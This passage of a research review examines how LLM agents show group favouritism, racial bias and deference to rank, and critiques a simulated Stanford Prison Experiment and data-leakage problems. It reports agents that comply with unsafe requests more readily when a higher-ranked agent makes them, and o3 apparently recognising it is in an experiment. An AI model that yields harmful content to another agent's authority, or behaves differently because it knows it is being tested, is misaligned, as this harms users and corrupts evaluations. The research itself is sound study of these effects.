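Arnold and colleagues attribute both effects to training, and the model's explanations support this. Its explanations for an estimate of 0.5 often included a statement that race was not taken into account. Among explanations for that estimate, 65% mentioned identity for the English word "Black" and 70% for the Spanish "afrodescendiente", but none did for the Spanish "negro". A human prejudice would probably apply to a group whatever the word for it, so this looks more like a learned reaction to particular words. The evidence is indirect because the study did not compare any model before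 and after the relevant training.

The other models did not share Luna's pattern. GPT-5.6 Terra, at low effort, ignored white participants more often than Black ones (47% versus 35%). Claude Opus 5 never ignored anyone and rated Black participants slightly higher. A safety filter blocked 66% of Claude Fable 5.1's sessions with a Black participant and 41% of those with a white one before the model could answer. The direction of racial bias in one model therefore does not reliably predict its direction in another.

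### Siding with one's own group

Li and colleagues found in-group favouritism, meaning better treatment of those who share one's group label, when they gave both agents a persona. In debates between GPT-4o agents with racial personas, an agent adopted its partner's stance in 64.0% of cases on average, but in 69.8% when both had the same race. For Gemini, the figures were 33.7% and 46.0%. The effect appeared in 11 of 12 combinations of model, task and type of label, though it was small on most of the science questions.

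Agents with richer personas also trust similar peers more. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a full persona and two peers, one similar to it and one dissimilar. On questions the agent had answered correctly on its own, the two peers argued for different wrong answers. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the small model Qwen3-8B all adopted the similar peer's error more often, and the preference grew with the similarity. It nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the personas but kept the arguments unchanged. When one peer was right, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored the correct answer if it came from the dissimilar peer.

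Even an arbitrary group label can affect trust between agents. Henri Tajfel's minimal group experiments, begun around 1970, showed that people favour their own group when the groups mean nothing. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted the design for 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered questions after seeing seven peers, from either its own group or another, give the same wrong answer. The groups were Blue and Green in one version, AI assistants and humans in another, and different model families in a third.

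The table shows the share of trials in which the model followed the group's wrong answer instead of its own judgement. The last row comes from a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues with human participants.

| Division into groups | No groups | Own group wrong | Other group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
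| Model families | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| People (Abrams and colleagues) | 32% | 58% | 8% |

The models shifted in the same directions as people, but their own group influenced them much less. It raised conformity by about a quarter on average in the models and nearly doubled it in people. The models reacted mostly by ignoring the other group, which protected them from error here only because that group was always wrong.

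Models also responded differently from people when one peer contradicted a mistaken majority by giving the right answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, one such peer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When Soffer and colleagues added one correct peer from the other group to a mistaken majority from the model's own group, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. A correct peer from the model's own group made no significant difference. A simulated jury with a lone dissenter could therefore produce the opposite of the human result.

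These models had to answer immediately. When they were instructed to reason step by step first, conformity in the condition without groups fell to 6.7%, and most effects of group membership became too small to distinguish from chance.

### When the other group is human

The division between AI assistants and humans is the exception in the table. The models followed other AI assistants more than peers with no label, but they did not significantly discount a human majority.

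In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups and had each agent share out points between two others. The agent chose one of 13 splits, where a better result for one recipient meant a worse result for the other. Agents favoured members of their own group. When the prompt described the other group as human, this preference vanished under all three payoff schemes. The preference could return when an agent was unsure whether the other party was really human.

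Wang and colleagues conclude that models have learned group bias from human writing, and that a separate norm of fairness towards humans restrains it. Soffer and colleagues also think training in deference to humans is a likely cause, but they mention a simpler possible explanation for their own result. A model may assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human. If so, the label "human" would add no information, and one would expect no change from the baseline.

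This matters for social simulation because the agents are supposed to be playing people. A prompt that calls the others "agents" may produce more hostility between groups than one that calls them "people", even if the scenario is otherwise the same.

### Stakes, norms and reputation

The agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave up nothing when they favoured their own group, since the points always went to others. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether this affects favouritism. The study covered 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, including several from 2026. Eight agents were split into two arbitrarily named groups. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made separate decisions, some with the record of those rounds in its prompt and some without. Chen measured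 favouritism as the points for the agent's own group minus the points for the other group.

When the agents could keep no points for themselves, the label alone had a large effect. GPT-4.1 mini gave its own group 6.2 points more than it would have without labels, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave 9.6 more. When the agents could keep points, these effects fell to 1.8 and 2.3. Merely deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" made the most extreme split, ten points to none, less than half as common. Chen concludes that a model is more likely to act out its group membership when it has no points of its own at stake.

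The group label matters less when agents have something to lose, but the raw figures exaggerate the change because an agent that keeps four of its ten points has only six left to divide. In one version of the test, agents that kept about four points still favoured their own group by about 2.6 points, a sizeable share of the remaining six.

Once giving had a cost, past behaviour became more important than the label. The record of ten rounds added 3.8 points of favouritism in GPT-4.1 mini and 7.8 in GPT-5.6 Terra. To find out what in the record mattered, Chen replaced it with invented histories:

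- If each group had favoured its own members, agents did the same.
- If everyone had always split the points evenly, favouritism fell to between 0 and 1.6 points in the OpenAI models.
- If the agent's own group had favoured the other one, the agent did so too. The preference for the other group ranged from 0.8 points in the weakest model to 9.0 in GPT-5.6 Terra.

Chen attributes the last result to agents conforming to the behaviour they have observed. The result is hard to reconcile with a fixed loyalty to the group, or with a model that only repeats accounts of such experiments from its training data.

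An individual's reputation could override this. In another invented history, each group favoured its own members, but one member of the agent's group had been stingy towards the agent and one outsider had been generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the member of their own group. Arnold and colleagues found that evidence could similarly override racial labels. When their models learned after each of 12 rounds whether the participant had told the truth, the racial gap in estimated reliability ended below 0.02 in four of the five configurations they tested.

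Some of the newest models in Chen's study showed no favouritism at first. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also split them evenly. But both favoured their own group by more than 5 points after reading a history in which everyone else favoured theirs. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured its own group by only 0.8 points, although it copied generosity towards the other group more readily. All three models would have appeared unbiased in a test that gave them only a group label.

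The size of these effects depends on the prompt's wording. A plain-prose version of the prompt removed the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini. Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for the nine stronger OpenAI models. The game measures generosity, so its results may not apply to whether an agent believes what another agent tells it.

### Real and simulated partisans

Few of these experiments have a direct human counterpart. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) started from four published results on American Democrats and Republicans. Two came from a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another. The other two came from a trust game, in which the money one person sends triples before it reaches the recipient, who decides how much to send back.

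The researchers used base models because they argue that training a model as an assistant replaces many human voices with one helpful character. They generated long life stories through simulated interviews and matched each real participant to the story with the closest demographic details. They also told the model what year it was and filtered out answers that did not fit the character. The table compares people with the model Mistral Small on how much more they gave to members of their own party, averaged over the two parties.

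| Game and year of study | Real participants | Simulated, with year and filter | Simulated, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 2.40 | 2.38 | 1.14 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 1.94 | 1.75 | 1.12 |

The full method matched the human averages closely. Without the two additions, the same model and life stories gave weaker results, so a detailed persona was not enough by itself. Some errors don't show in the averages. In the 2015 trust game, for example, the simulated Democrats favoured their own party by 0.50, compared with 0.65 for real Democrats.

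Moon and colleagues then used the simulation to investigate why partisan favouritism was so much larger in the 2019 dictator game than in the 2014 one. The 2019 researchers had suggested that Americans had become more partisan. The two studies' instructions also differed, and the 2019 version ended with a reminder in bold type of the other player's party. Moon and colleagues simulated every combination of year, instructions and participants. Changing the instructions increased the gap by 1.18, while changing the year increased it by 0.40.

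The original studies were published years before the model's release, so their results may have been in its training data. This makes the close match with the human averages weaker evidence. The estimate about the instructions is less likely to come from memorized results, because the original researchers never ran most of those combinations, but this also means there is no human result to check it against.

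## How bosses and subordinates behave

Labels for race or party divide agents into groups, and job titles can also rank them, as when a principal has authority over a teacher. People of different rank tend to differ in how often they say "I", how much they pick up the other person's way of speaking, whom they believe and what they agree to do. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested whether agents show the same four patterns.

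### Fourteen pairs of jobs

The researchers chose 14 pairs of jobs in which one person outranks the other, such as principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, bishop and priest, head chef and sous chef, and lead developer and junior developer. They searched for people with each job in PersonaHub, a collection of more than 200,000 short descriptions of people, and formed about ten pairs of characters for each pair of jobs. A typical description is one sentence long, such as "a history teacher who is also a Whig party sympathizer".

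Three people then judged 50 of the pairs. On average, they saw a difference in rank in 96.5% of them, and they mostly agreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This check doesn't rule out other differences between the characters.

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Microsoft's Phi-3-Med, and a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Each conversation lasted 10 to 15 turns, with one model playing both characters. The two GPT models ran inside Sotopia, a ready-made environment for simulated social encounters, while the researchers prompted the other four directly. Differences between the GPT models and the rest may therefore come partly from the set-up.

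### "I" and "we"

The human finding about pronouns comes from five studies of people in conversation, reported in *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Graesser, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2014). High-status people used "I", "me" and "my" less often, and "we" and "you" more often. The researchers linked higher rank to attention to others and lower rank to attention to oneself. According to The American Scholar's *The Powerless I*, the pattern held in both speech and writing, whether the status differences were real or created by the researchers.

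Vijjini and colleagues looked for the same pattern in agents by giving each pair a joint task, such as designing a school curriculum. They collected 576 conversations and calculated what percentage of each speaker's words were pronouns.

| Model | "I" words, subordinate | "I" words, boss | "We" words, subordinate | "We" words, boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08% | 2.02% | 3.91% | 4.07% |
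| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.48% | 2.39% | 4.13% | 4.30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.80% | 0.79% |
| Phi-3-Med | 0.35% | 0.36% | 1.30% | 1.34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.32% | 1.66% | 2.94% | 3.66% |
| GPT-5 | 1.15% | 0.77% | 3.15% | 3.71% |

A GPT-4.1 subordinate uses about 23 "I" words per 1,000 words, and its boss uses about 17. The two Llama models show statistically significant differences in the same direction, but these amount to less than one "I" word and less than two "we" words per 1,000. Qwen and Phi show no effect. On this measure, only the GPT models fit Vijjini's description, quoted in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* (Dolan, 2026): "When we tell a chatbot it's the boss, it starts talking like a boss."

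The division of work may explain much of the effect. In one GPT-4.1 conversation, a lab assistant asks questions, thanks the senior scientist and offers to write a summary, while the scientist talks about the lab's standards and what "we" should do. "I" words make up 6.25% of the assistant's words and 2.13% of the scientist's. Anyone who volunteers for tasks will say "I'll" a lot, and human subordinates may do the same.

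The opening of a conversation also affects the gap in "I" words. When Vijjini and colleagues had the small Llama model continue human dialogues from about the halfway point, the gap grew from 0.06 to 0.31 percentage points. They describe the change as minor, although it made the gap about five times as large.

### Matching a partner's style

People also tend to copy small features of each other's language without noticing. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, measured this reply by reply, using eight kinds of common words such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. For a speaker b, a partner a and a kind of word m, their score is

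C(b, a) = P(b's reply contains m, given that a's message did) − P(b's reply contains m).

The matching score is how much more often a person uses a type of word when replying to messages that contain it than in all their replies. If a lawyer uses a quantifier such as "many" in 30% of all replies to a Justice but in 36% of replies to messages that contain one, the score is 6 points. In 50,389 exchanges from the US Supreme Court, lawyers matched the Justices more than the Justices matched them. Lawyers also matched more closely the Justices who later voted against their side, which suggests that needing someone's support has an effect like that of lower status. On Wikipedia, editors matched administrators more than they matched other editors. Administrators matched others less after their promotion than before, so personality alone doesn't explain the pattern.

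This human benchmark is disputed. *Not that much power* (Xu, Cole and Reitter, 2018) reanalysed the same two datasets with a statistical model that included the length of the message a speaker was answering. The effect of power then disappeared on Wikipedia and reversed in the Supreme Court. Xu and colleagues suspect that the original result arose because power is correlated with how long people talk, but they call for further work to confirm this.

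Vijjini and colleagues instead measured whether speakers shift toward the word use typical of the other person's job. They first simulated conversations between two people with the same job to find how often they use each of eight kinds of words. In their hypothetical example, pronouns make up 1% of the words when principals talk to principals and 4% when teachers talk to teachers. A principal talking to a teacher counts as matching if the principal's rate is closer to 4% than to 1%, and the teacher counts as matching if the teacher's rate is closer to 1%. A speaker's score is the number of kinds of words on which they match.

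Across 1,270 conversations, subordinates scored between 6.6 and 7.1 in the four open-weight models, and bosses between 6.0 and 7.0. Subordinates scored higher in every model, but the difference was never statistically significant. Bosses and subordinates therefore matched each other almost equally, whereas Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found the matching to be uneven.

If rank had no effect on style, a speaker's rate would fall closer to the partner's baseline about half the time, which gives a score of four. The GPT models scored between 3.9 and 4.2, about what chance would produce, though Vijjini and colleagues suggest that training for concise, neutral replies made these models match less.

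The high scores are also odd because accommodation ought to bring speakers together, not make them trade places. In the example, the midpoint between the two baselines is 2.5%. If the principal and the teacher both moved to the same rate, at most one of them could count as matching. Both count only if the principal ends up above 2.5% and the teacher below it, so the principal now uses more pronouns than the teacher. In the small Llama model, subordinates scored 7.1 and bosses 6.7, so on average the two speakers had traded places on at least 5.8 of the eight kinds of words. These scores may therefore have more to do with the baselines than with one agent adapting to another.

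In the Science News article *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini says that models simply copy the dynamics of real conversations. The near-equal matching looks like evidence against this, unless human text itself contains little asymmetry to copy, which may be the case if Xu and colleagues are right.

### Winning an argument

Authority bias is people's tendency to give a statement more weight when it comes from a high-status source than from a low-status one. To test agents for it, Vijjini and colleagues took the first two messages of conversations from a dataset called DailyPersuasion. In the first message, one speaker argues for something, such as spending on space research, and in the second, the other speaker objects. The argument came from the boss in one condition and from the subordinate in the other. The agents then wrote the rest of the conversation.

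The researchers matched topics to jobs, for example pairing education with principals and teachers. They found no suitable topic for chefs, sales staff or customer service staff, which left 11 pairs. GPT-5 then judged whether the second speaker had come to agree with the first. The table also includes results for compliance with unsafe requests.

| Model | Subordinate persuades boss | Boss persuades subordinate | Boss complies with subordinate | Subordinate complies with boss |
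|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Bosses were more persuasive than subordinates in all six models. Qwen bosses won 30.9% of their debates and Qwen subordinates won 25%. With GPT-5, the figures were 18.2% and 15.7%. Most attempts at persuasion failed, whether a boss or a subordinate made them.

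Most of the successes were partial. Qwen's bosses partly convinced 21.4% of listeners and fully convinced 9.5%, while its subordinates partly convinced 17.8% and fully convinced 7.2%. The listener's objection came from the dataset, so a "persuaded" agent gave up a position that the researchers had written into its history and that the model might not have taken by itself.

The size of the effect is uncertain for at least one model, the large Llama, whose gap is 1.6 points in the main results but between 5.2 and 5.6 in the paper's breakdown by turn. The sample may also be small. Vijjini and colleagues mention ten conversations for each pair of jobs. If that was the total for each model and condition, GPT-5's gap of 2.5 points would amount to about three conversations out of 110. The agreement among six models is better evidence for a real effect than any single result.

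### Requests that an agent should refuse

In an experiment published in 1963, Stanley Milgram found that people would give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks when an authority figure told them to. Vijjini and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in agents. One character made a request from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of prompts that models should refuse, and the other character responded. The requests vary in seriousness, and the paper's example is a request for a dirty joke.

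Subordinates complied more often than bosses in every model. The differences are small in percentage points but larger in proportion. With GPT-4.1, subordinates complied in 9.8% of cases when the boss asked, about 60% more often than bosses did when the subordinate asked (6.1%). These figures include partial compliance, such as giving a hint or refusing but still including some of the requested content, which again made up most of the total.

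Milgram's participants believed they were hurting someone, and many were visibly distressed. An agent that tells a joke in poor taste faces nothing similar, so the agent experiment can be used to compare the direction of authority's effect on agents and people, but not its strength. The agent experiment also has no human control group, and nobody knows how often real teachers would go along with the same requests from a principal.

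Chaturvedi told Dolan that the mechanism that makes a chatbot sound natural can also make it give in to unsafe requests. If one mechanism caused both, the models with the most human-like pronouns should also show the largest effects of rank on compliance. GPT-4.1 fits this pattern, with the strongest pronoun effect and the largest gap in compliance. But Qwen has no pronoun effect and the second-largest gap, while GPT-5 has a strong pronoun effect and one of the smaller gaps. The six models show no clear connection between pronoun use and compliance gaps, though six are too few to settle the question.

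### The reliability of the judge

All the figures for persuasion and compliance depend on GPT-5's verdicts, including its verdicts on its own conversations. To check them, Vijjini and colleagues showed three people 300 conversations with GPT-5's verdicts and asked whether they agreed. They agreed with 80% of the verdicts on persuasion and 83% of those on compliance. Agreement fell to 65% and 68% when the verdicts had to distinguish partial from full cases, so the researchers combined those categories.

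Seeing the verdict first may have made people more likely to accept it. The checked conversations came from the small Llama model, Qwen and Gemma, a Google model that was not among the six in the main experiment. None came from a GPT model, so the check is no evidence of how well GPT-5 judged itself.

Even at a rate of 20%, random errors by the judge would not create the gaps of 2 to 6 points. Suppose the judge misclassifies 20% of persuaded listeners and 20% of unpersuaded ones. If the true share of persuaded listeners is p, the measured share will be 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Qwen's 25.0% and 30.9% would then correspond to true rates of about 8% and 18%. Such errors distort the percentages badly, but they make a real gap look smaller.

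Errors that depend on rank are more serious. A teacher who disagrees with a principal may begin by praising the idea, and a judge could mistake this politeness for partial agreement. Since most of the successes were partial, such mistakes could account for some of the effect. Separate accuracy figures for bosses and subordinates would reveal such errors, but Vijjini and colleagues report only one figure per model and task.

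### Changes during a conversation

Vijjini and colleagues also measured the four patterns after 5, 10 and 15 turns. They conclude that the effects of rank on pronouns, persuasion and compliance are strongest at the start and then fade, though the fading is slight. Qwen's gap in persuasion went from 5.9 points to 5.5 to 5.1, and GPT-5's from 2.9 to 3.0 to 2.8. The gaps in compliance hardly changed. In GPT-5, the difference in "I" words shrank from 0.52 to 0.40 points, but the difference in "we" words grew from 0.46 to 0.55.

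Persuasion became slightly less common, falling from 30.9% to 28.5% for Qwen's bosses. Some agents, whatever their rank, evidently seemed convinced after five turns but not after fifteen.

Style matching increased in the smaller models. Qwen's subordinates went from matching on 6.0 of the eight kinds of words to 6.9. This may mean that agents adapt to each other as they talk, but longer conversations also give steadier word counts, and noisy counts push the score towards the chance level of four. The score could therefore rise even if the agents' style stayed the same.

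### Authority or deference

The results show that rank matters, but they can't separate the effect of the speaker's rank from that of the listener's, because one is always a principal and the other a teacher. If the advantage a speaker gets from having the higher rank simply adds to the advantage from the listener having the lower one, the experiment measures only the sum. For Qwen that sum is 5.9 percentage points, which could mean that agents believe bosses, that agents playing subordinates give way to anyone, or that agents playing bosses are stubborn.

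Conversations between equals would separate these possibilities. If a principal persuaded teachers no more often than another teacher did, *a* would be zero. Vijjini and colleagues simulated same-job conversations for their measure of style, but not for persuasion or compliance. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by giving a persona to only one of the two agents.

The personas are a further complication because some describe personality as well as a job. One judge is "seldom swayed by emotional arguments", and one assistant coach respects her superior's decisions but voices her own opinions when necessary. Such descriptions can make a character firm or compliant regardless of its title.

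The speakers' messages also differ. In a sample conversation about compliance, a judge repeatedly rejects a lawyer's answers as too vague and demands more detail, until the lawyer invents a list of complaints about a neighbour. The lawyer may be responding to the pressure more than to the judge's rank. A fair test of rank would require bosses and subordinates to send identical messages.

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, came closer to such a test. Two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better, a question with no correct answer, and gave scores during the discussion. One agent always had the label "General Public". The other had the same label or one of nine titles, including Judge, Supervisor and Expert. In one experiment, the researchers kept the text of a conversation between two ordinary agents and changed only the second agent's label before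 asking for scores.

With GPT-4o and the larger of two sets of writing samples, an ordinary second agent agreed with the first agent's initial choice of text in 91.3% of cases. When the second agent had a title, it agreed in only 54% to 74% of cases, although the conversation was word for word the same. The first agent moved towards titled partners. Its agreement with an Attorney, for example, rose from 66.3% to 77.5% by the fourth turn, but its agreement with another ordinary agent also rose, from 91.3% to 98.8%. Choi and colleagues conclude that authority works mainly because the titled agent keeps its position while the ordinary agent remains flexible.

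If that is also true of principals and teachers, the gap in persuasion may come more from bosses resisting persuasion than from subordinates deferring. However, with DeepSeek R1 and the smaller set of samples, titles did not lower the initial agreement. GPT-4o's titled agents also rated the two texts as equal in 12% to 45% of cases when they talked freely, so part of their apparent independence may be indecision.

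The kind of authority also mattered, at least in GPT-4o. In free conversation about the larger set of samples, the ordinary agent's agreement rose by 6 to 10 points by the fourth turn when its partner was an expert, specialist, attorney, supervisor, leader or mentor. When the partner was a judge, a foreman or "management", the change ranged from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 4. Choi and colleagues report the same ranking for DeepSeek R1, but their figures for that model show no consistent advantage for expertise over formal position. The difference between expertise and formal position matters for the 14 pairs of jobs because many of the bosses probably also know more than their subordinates. A junior developer who accepts a lead developer's argument may be trusting the lead's experience or obeying a superior, and an experiment that varies rank and expertise together cannot distinguish the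 two.

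## Guards, prisoners and the problem of famous experiments

Prison guards have far more power than prisoners, and in a famous 1971 experiment at Stanford University, students playing guards in a mock prison began to abuse those playing prisoners. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, gave the same two roles to language-model agents and found that conversations could turn hostile even when the prompt gave neither agent a personality. But the models' training data almost certainly includes accounts of the Stanford experiment, so the agents may have been repeating what those accounts describe.

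### The Stanford Prison Experiment and its critics

The psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned the students to their roles at random. He planned to run the study for two weeks but stopped it after six days because of the guards' behaviour. He took the result as evidence that a situation can overpower the character of ordinary people.

Critics have since disputed several parts of this account. Thibault Le Texier, who went through the experiment's archives, reported in 2019 that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners and that the participants were almost never fully absorbed in the situation. One of the harshest guards has said he was deliberately playing a character from a prison film.

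The volunteers may also have been unusual. In 2007, Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland recruited students with two newspaper advertisements, one for a psychological study "of prison life" and one without those words. The prison advertisement attracted people who scored higher on aggressiveness and authoritarianism and lower on empathy. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another mock prison with the BBC and published the results in 2006. The guards were reluctant to use their power, and the prisoners eventually overthrew them.

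If the Stanford guards were following instructions and acting out a stereotype, an agent that does the same may resemble them closely. In that case, neither the guards' behaviour nor the agent's is evidence that a role by itself makes anyone cruel.

### One guard and one prisoner

Campedelli and colleagues used five open-weight models: Llama 3, Orca 2, Command R, Mixtral and Mistral. All are far weaker than the models of 2026. The prompt placed both agents in a prison. The guard's goal was to keep control and prevent rebellion and insubordination, while the prisoner's was to get either an extra hour in the yard or the guard's help to escape. The guard spoke first and last, sending ten messages while the prisoner sent nine.

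The guard could be abusive or respectful and the prisoner rebellious or peaceful, giving four pairings. In a fifth pairing, the blank condition, the prompts gave neither agent a personality. Half of the scenarios included a warning that the conversation might become toxic or abusive. Half included a statement that the researchers wanted to replicate the "infamous" Stanford experiment.

With five personality combinations, two goals and two optional passages, each model had 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 scenarios, or 200 across the five models. The paper once gives 200 as the number per model, but the researchers ran each scenario ten times and report 2,000 conversations, so 200 must be the total.

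Thirteen researchers read the conversations and recorded whether the prisoner had persuaded the guard. A classifier called ToxiGen-RoBERTa estimated the probability that each message was toxic, and messages that scored above 0.5 counted as toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool scored harassment and violence separately, with similar results.

### Agents that lost their roles

Many conversations were unusable because an agent spoke for its partner or switched roles. This happened in 90.5% of the conversations with Mistral and 72.75% of those with Mixtral, and the researchers dropped both models. The failure rate was 37% for Orca 2, 13.25% for Llama 3 and 1.5% for Command R, which left 993 valid conversations from these three models.

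In one failed conversation, Mistral's guard wrote a whole scene in its first message, including the prisoner's replies. In the guard's second message, the prisoner had already served the sentence and was thanking the guard for the "tough love". Mixtral's agents added stage directions in brackets, although the prompt forbade narration, and its guard eventually spoke as the prisoner. These errors are understandable in a program that continues text, because a prisoner's line usually follows a guard's in a script. Size alone doesn't explain them, because Llama 3 and Mistral were about equally small.

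Some agents stayed in role but did not pursue their assigned goal. When the prisoner's goal was to escape, Llama 3's prisoners did not mention escape in 90.9% of the valid conversations, and Orca 2's did not in 47.9%. Llama 3's prisoners obtained yard time in 65.3% of cases and help with an escape in 3.4%. These figures are generous because a guard who only promised to ask a supervisor counted as persuaded. Campedelli and colleagues suggest that the prisoners recognised escape as unlikely. Safety training may also have made the models reluctant to plan a crime, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

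### What made the guards hostile

The guard was more toxic than the prisoner in nearly every scenario, and the guard's personality had the largest effect on the conversation. The researchers estimated that an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by 25.3 percentage points compared with one with no assigned personality, and that a respectful guard lowered it by 12.4. A rebellious prisoner raised it by 10.2 points and a peaceful one by 2.6. The prisoner's goal made almost no difference.

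The comparisons with a blank guard are less precise than they look because blank guards only met blank prisoners. The data therefore don't show how much of the difference from the blank condition comes from each agent. The figures would fit the conversations equally well if both guard figures were five points higher and both prisoner figures five points lower. For the same reason, the researchers' suggestion that a submissive prisoner may encourage abuse has little support.

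Two comparisons avoid this problem:

- With the same kind of prisoner, the share of toxic messages was 25.3 + 12.4 = 37.7 points higher with an abusive guard than with a respectful one.
- Averaged over the two kinds of prisoner, it was about 32 points above the blank condition with an abusive guard and about 6 points below it with a respectful guard.

The blank conversations were therefore much closer to the respectful ones than to the abusive ones. Some hostility appeared without an instruction to be hostile, but most came from guards whose prompt told them to be merciless.

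Hostility in the simulation usually stayed level or peaked early and then declined, whereas in the popular account of Stanford the guards became crueller as the days passed. Campedelli and colleagues tested whether one agent's hostility predicted the other's next message and found no consistent pattern. With only ten messages from one agent and nine from the other, the test could easily miss a real effect. Still, the early peak suggests that the opening prompt established the hostility and the conversation did little to intensify it.

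### What the blank condition contained

Other researchers have described the blank result in stronger terms. *PAVE* (2026) attributes toxic and dehumanising language to the guard persona alone. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) says that assigning roles caused the antisocial behaviour, and calls it a parallel to the original experiment with people.

However, besides assigning a role, the blank prompt described a prison and gave the guard the goal of preventing rebellion and insubordination, which presents the prisoner as a threat. Half of the blank conversations included the warning about abuse and half included the reference to Stanford, so a quarter had both. Only a quarter had neither, or 20 conversations per model before the researchers removed failed ones.

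The two passages had little effect on toxicity, but the agents may still have been imitating the Stanford experiment. The passage that named the experiment also threatened to end the study if the agents fell below a minimum of decency, so the threat may have offset any abuse the name encouraged. A guard, a prisoner and a struggle for control may also have been enough to evoke the experiment without its name. Campedelli and colleagues assumed that all their models' training data included information about it.

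How much the source of the hostility matters depends on the purpose of the simulation. Campedelli and colleagues wanted to learn about agents, not reproduce human behaviour, and an abusive message is a problem whether the model learned it from accounts of Stanford, prison films or elsewhere. The source matters more for Campedelli's broader claim that roles and hierarchy alone can have negative outcomes, made in *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), an interview published by FBK, the Italian research institute behind much of the work. If the hostility comes from stories about prisons, there is no reason to expect it in other hierarchies, such as the workplaces in the previous experiments.

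### Repeating a result or producing it

Researchers call this problem data leakage, which means testing a model on material that was in its training data. Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that it affects simulations of known social phenomena in general. Agents may behave like people because they respond to one another as people do, or because the model has learned how such studies usually end. Both explanations predict the same transcripts, so researchers cannot use the transcripts to tell which is correct.

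Barrie and Törnberg critiqued an experiment with the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and each picks a letter. Both agents gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Over many rounds, the whole population tends to settle on one letter, although no agent can see the population. The researchers showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. They predicted less reliably that everyone would converge.

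Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original experiment, answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They argue that a model may recognise a game without using that knowledge to play it. The models they questioned also assumed that they had a single opponent. An agent with that belief would keep the first letter that worked, and since different pairs start with different letters, a population of such agents would not reach agreement. In addition, a small group of agents that kept using another letter could overturn an established one, which a memorised rule of sticking with whatever works doesn't predict.

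This is a good defence of the naming game, where a model cannot learn from the literature which letter will win. It would not work for an experiment with a well-known outcome. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this for the ultimatum game, where one player offers a share of some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People are known to reject low offers. In the researchers' informal tests in early 2024, most models' responses cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. The prison scenario has the same problem, since anyone who has heard of the Stanford experiment knows what the guards did.

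Asking a model whether it recognises an experiment is a weak test, because it may recognise the experiment without using that knowledge, or use it without mentioning it. Researchers can instead search the reasons that agents give while they play. *Machine Spirits*, a 2026 study of simulated asset markets, searched 1,800 explanations by OpenAI's o3 and found the phrase "previous experiments" and the name of Cars Hommes, an economist known for such market experiments. Most of the suspicious terms appeared only once or twice, but "laboratory" appeared 311 times, usually when o3 was working out how to earn more. The model had apparently identified its setting as an experiment. This is weaker evidence of prior knowledge than a recalled result, but it is still a problem for a simulation of ordinary traders.

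Research can influence people too. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. The Stanford guard who copied a film character is a similar case.

### Changing the script

Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising a famous experiment with new names or symbols probably won't help, because a model can still recognise its structure. They suggest inventing an entirely new game, but then researchers would need new human data to compare with the simulation.

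A more practical approach is to change a known experiment so that the remembered result would be wrong. For example, Chen used invented histories to reverse agents' usual favouritism towards their own group, although the agents may have been copying the pattern in the prompt. Such controls are rare. Chen cites an audit in which 90% of studies of simulated societies broke at least one principle of validity.

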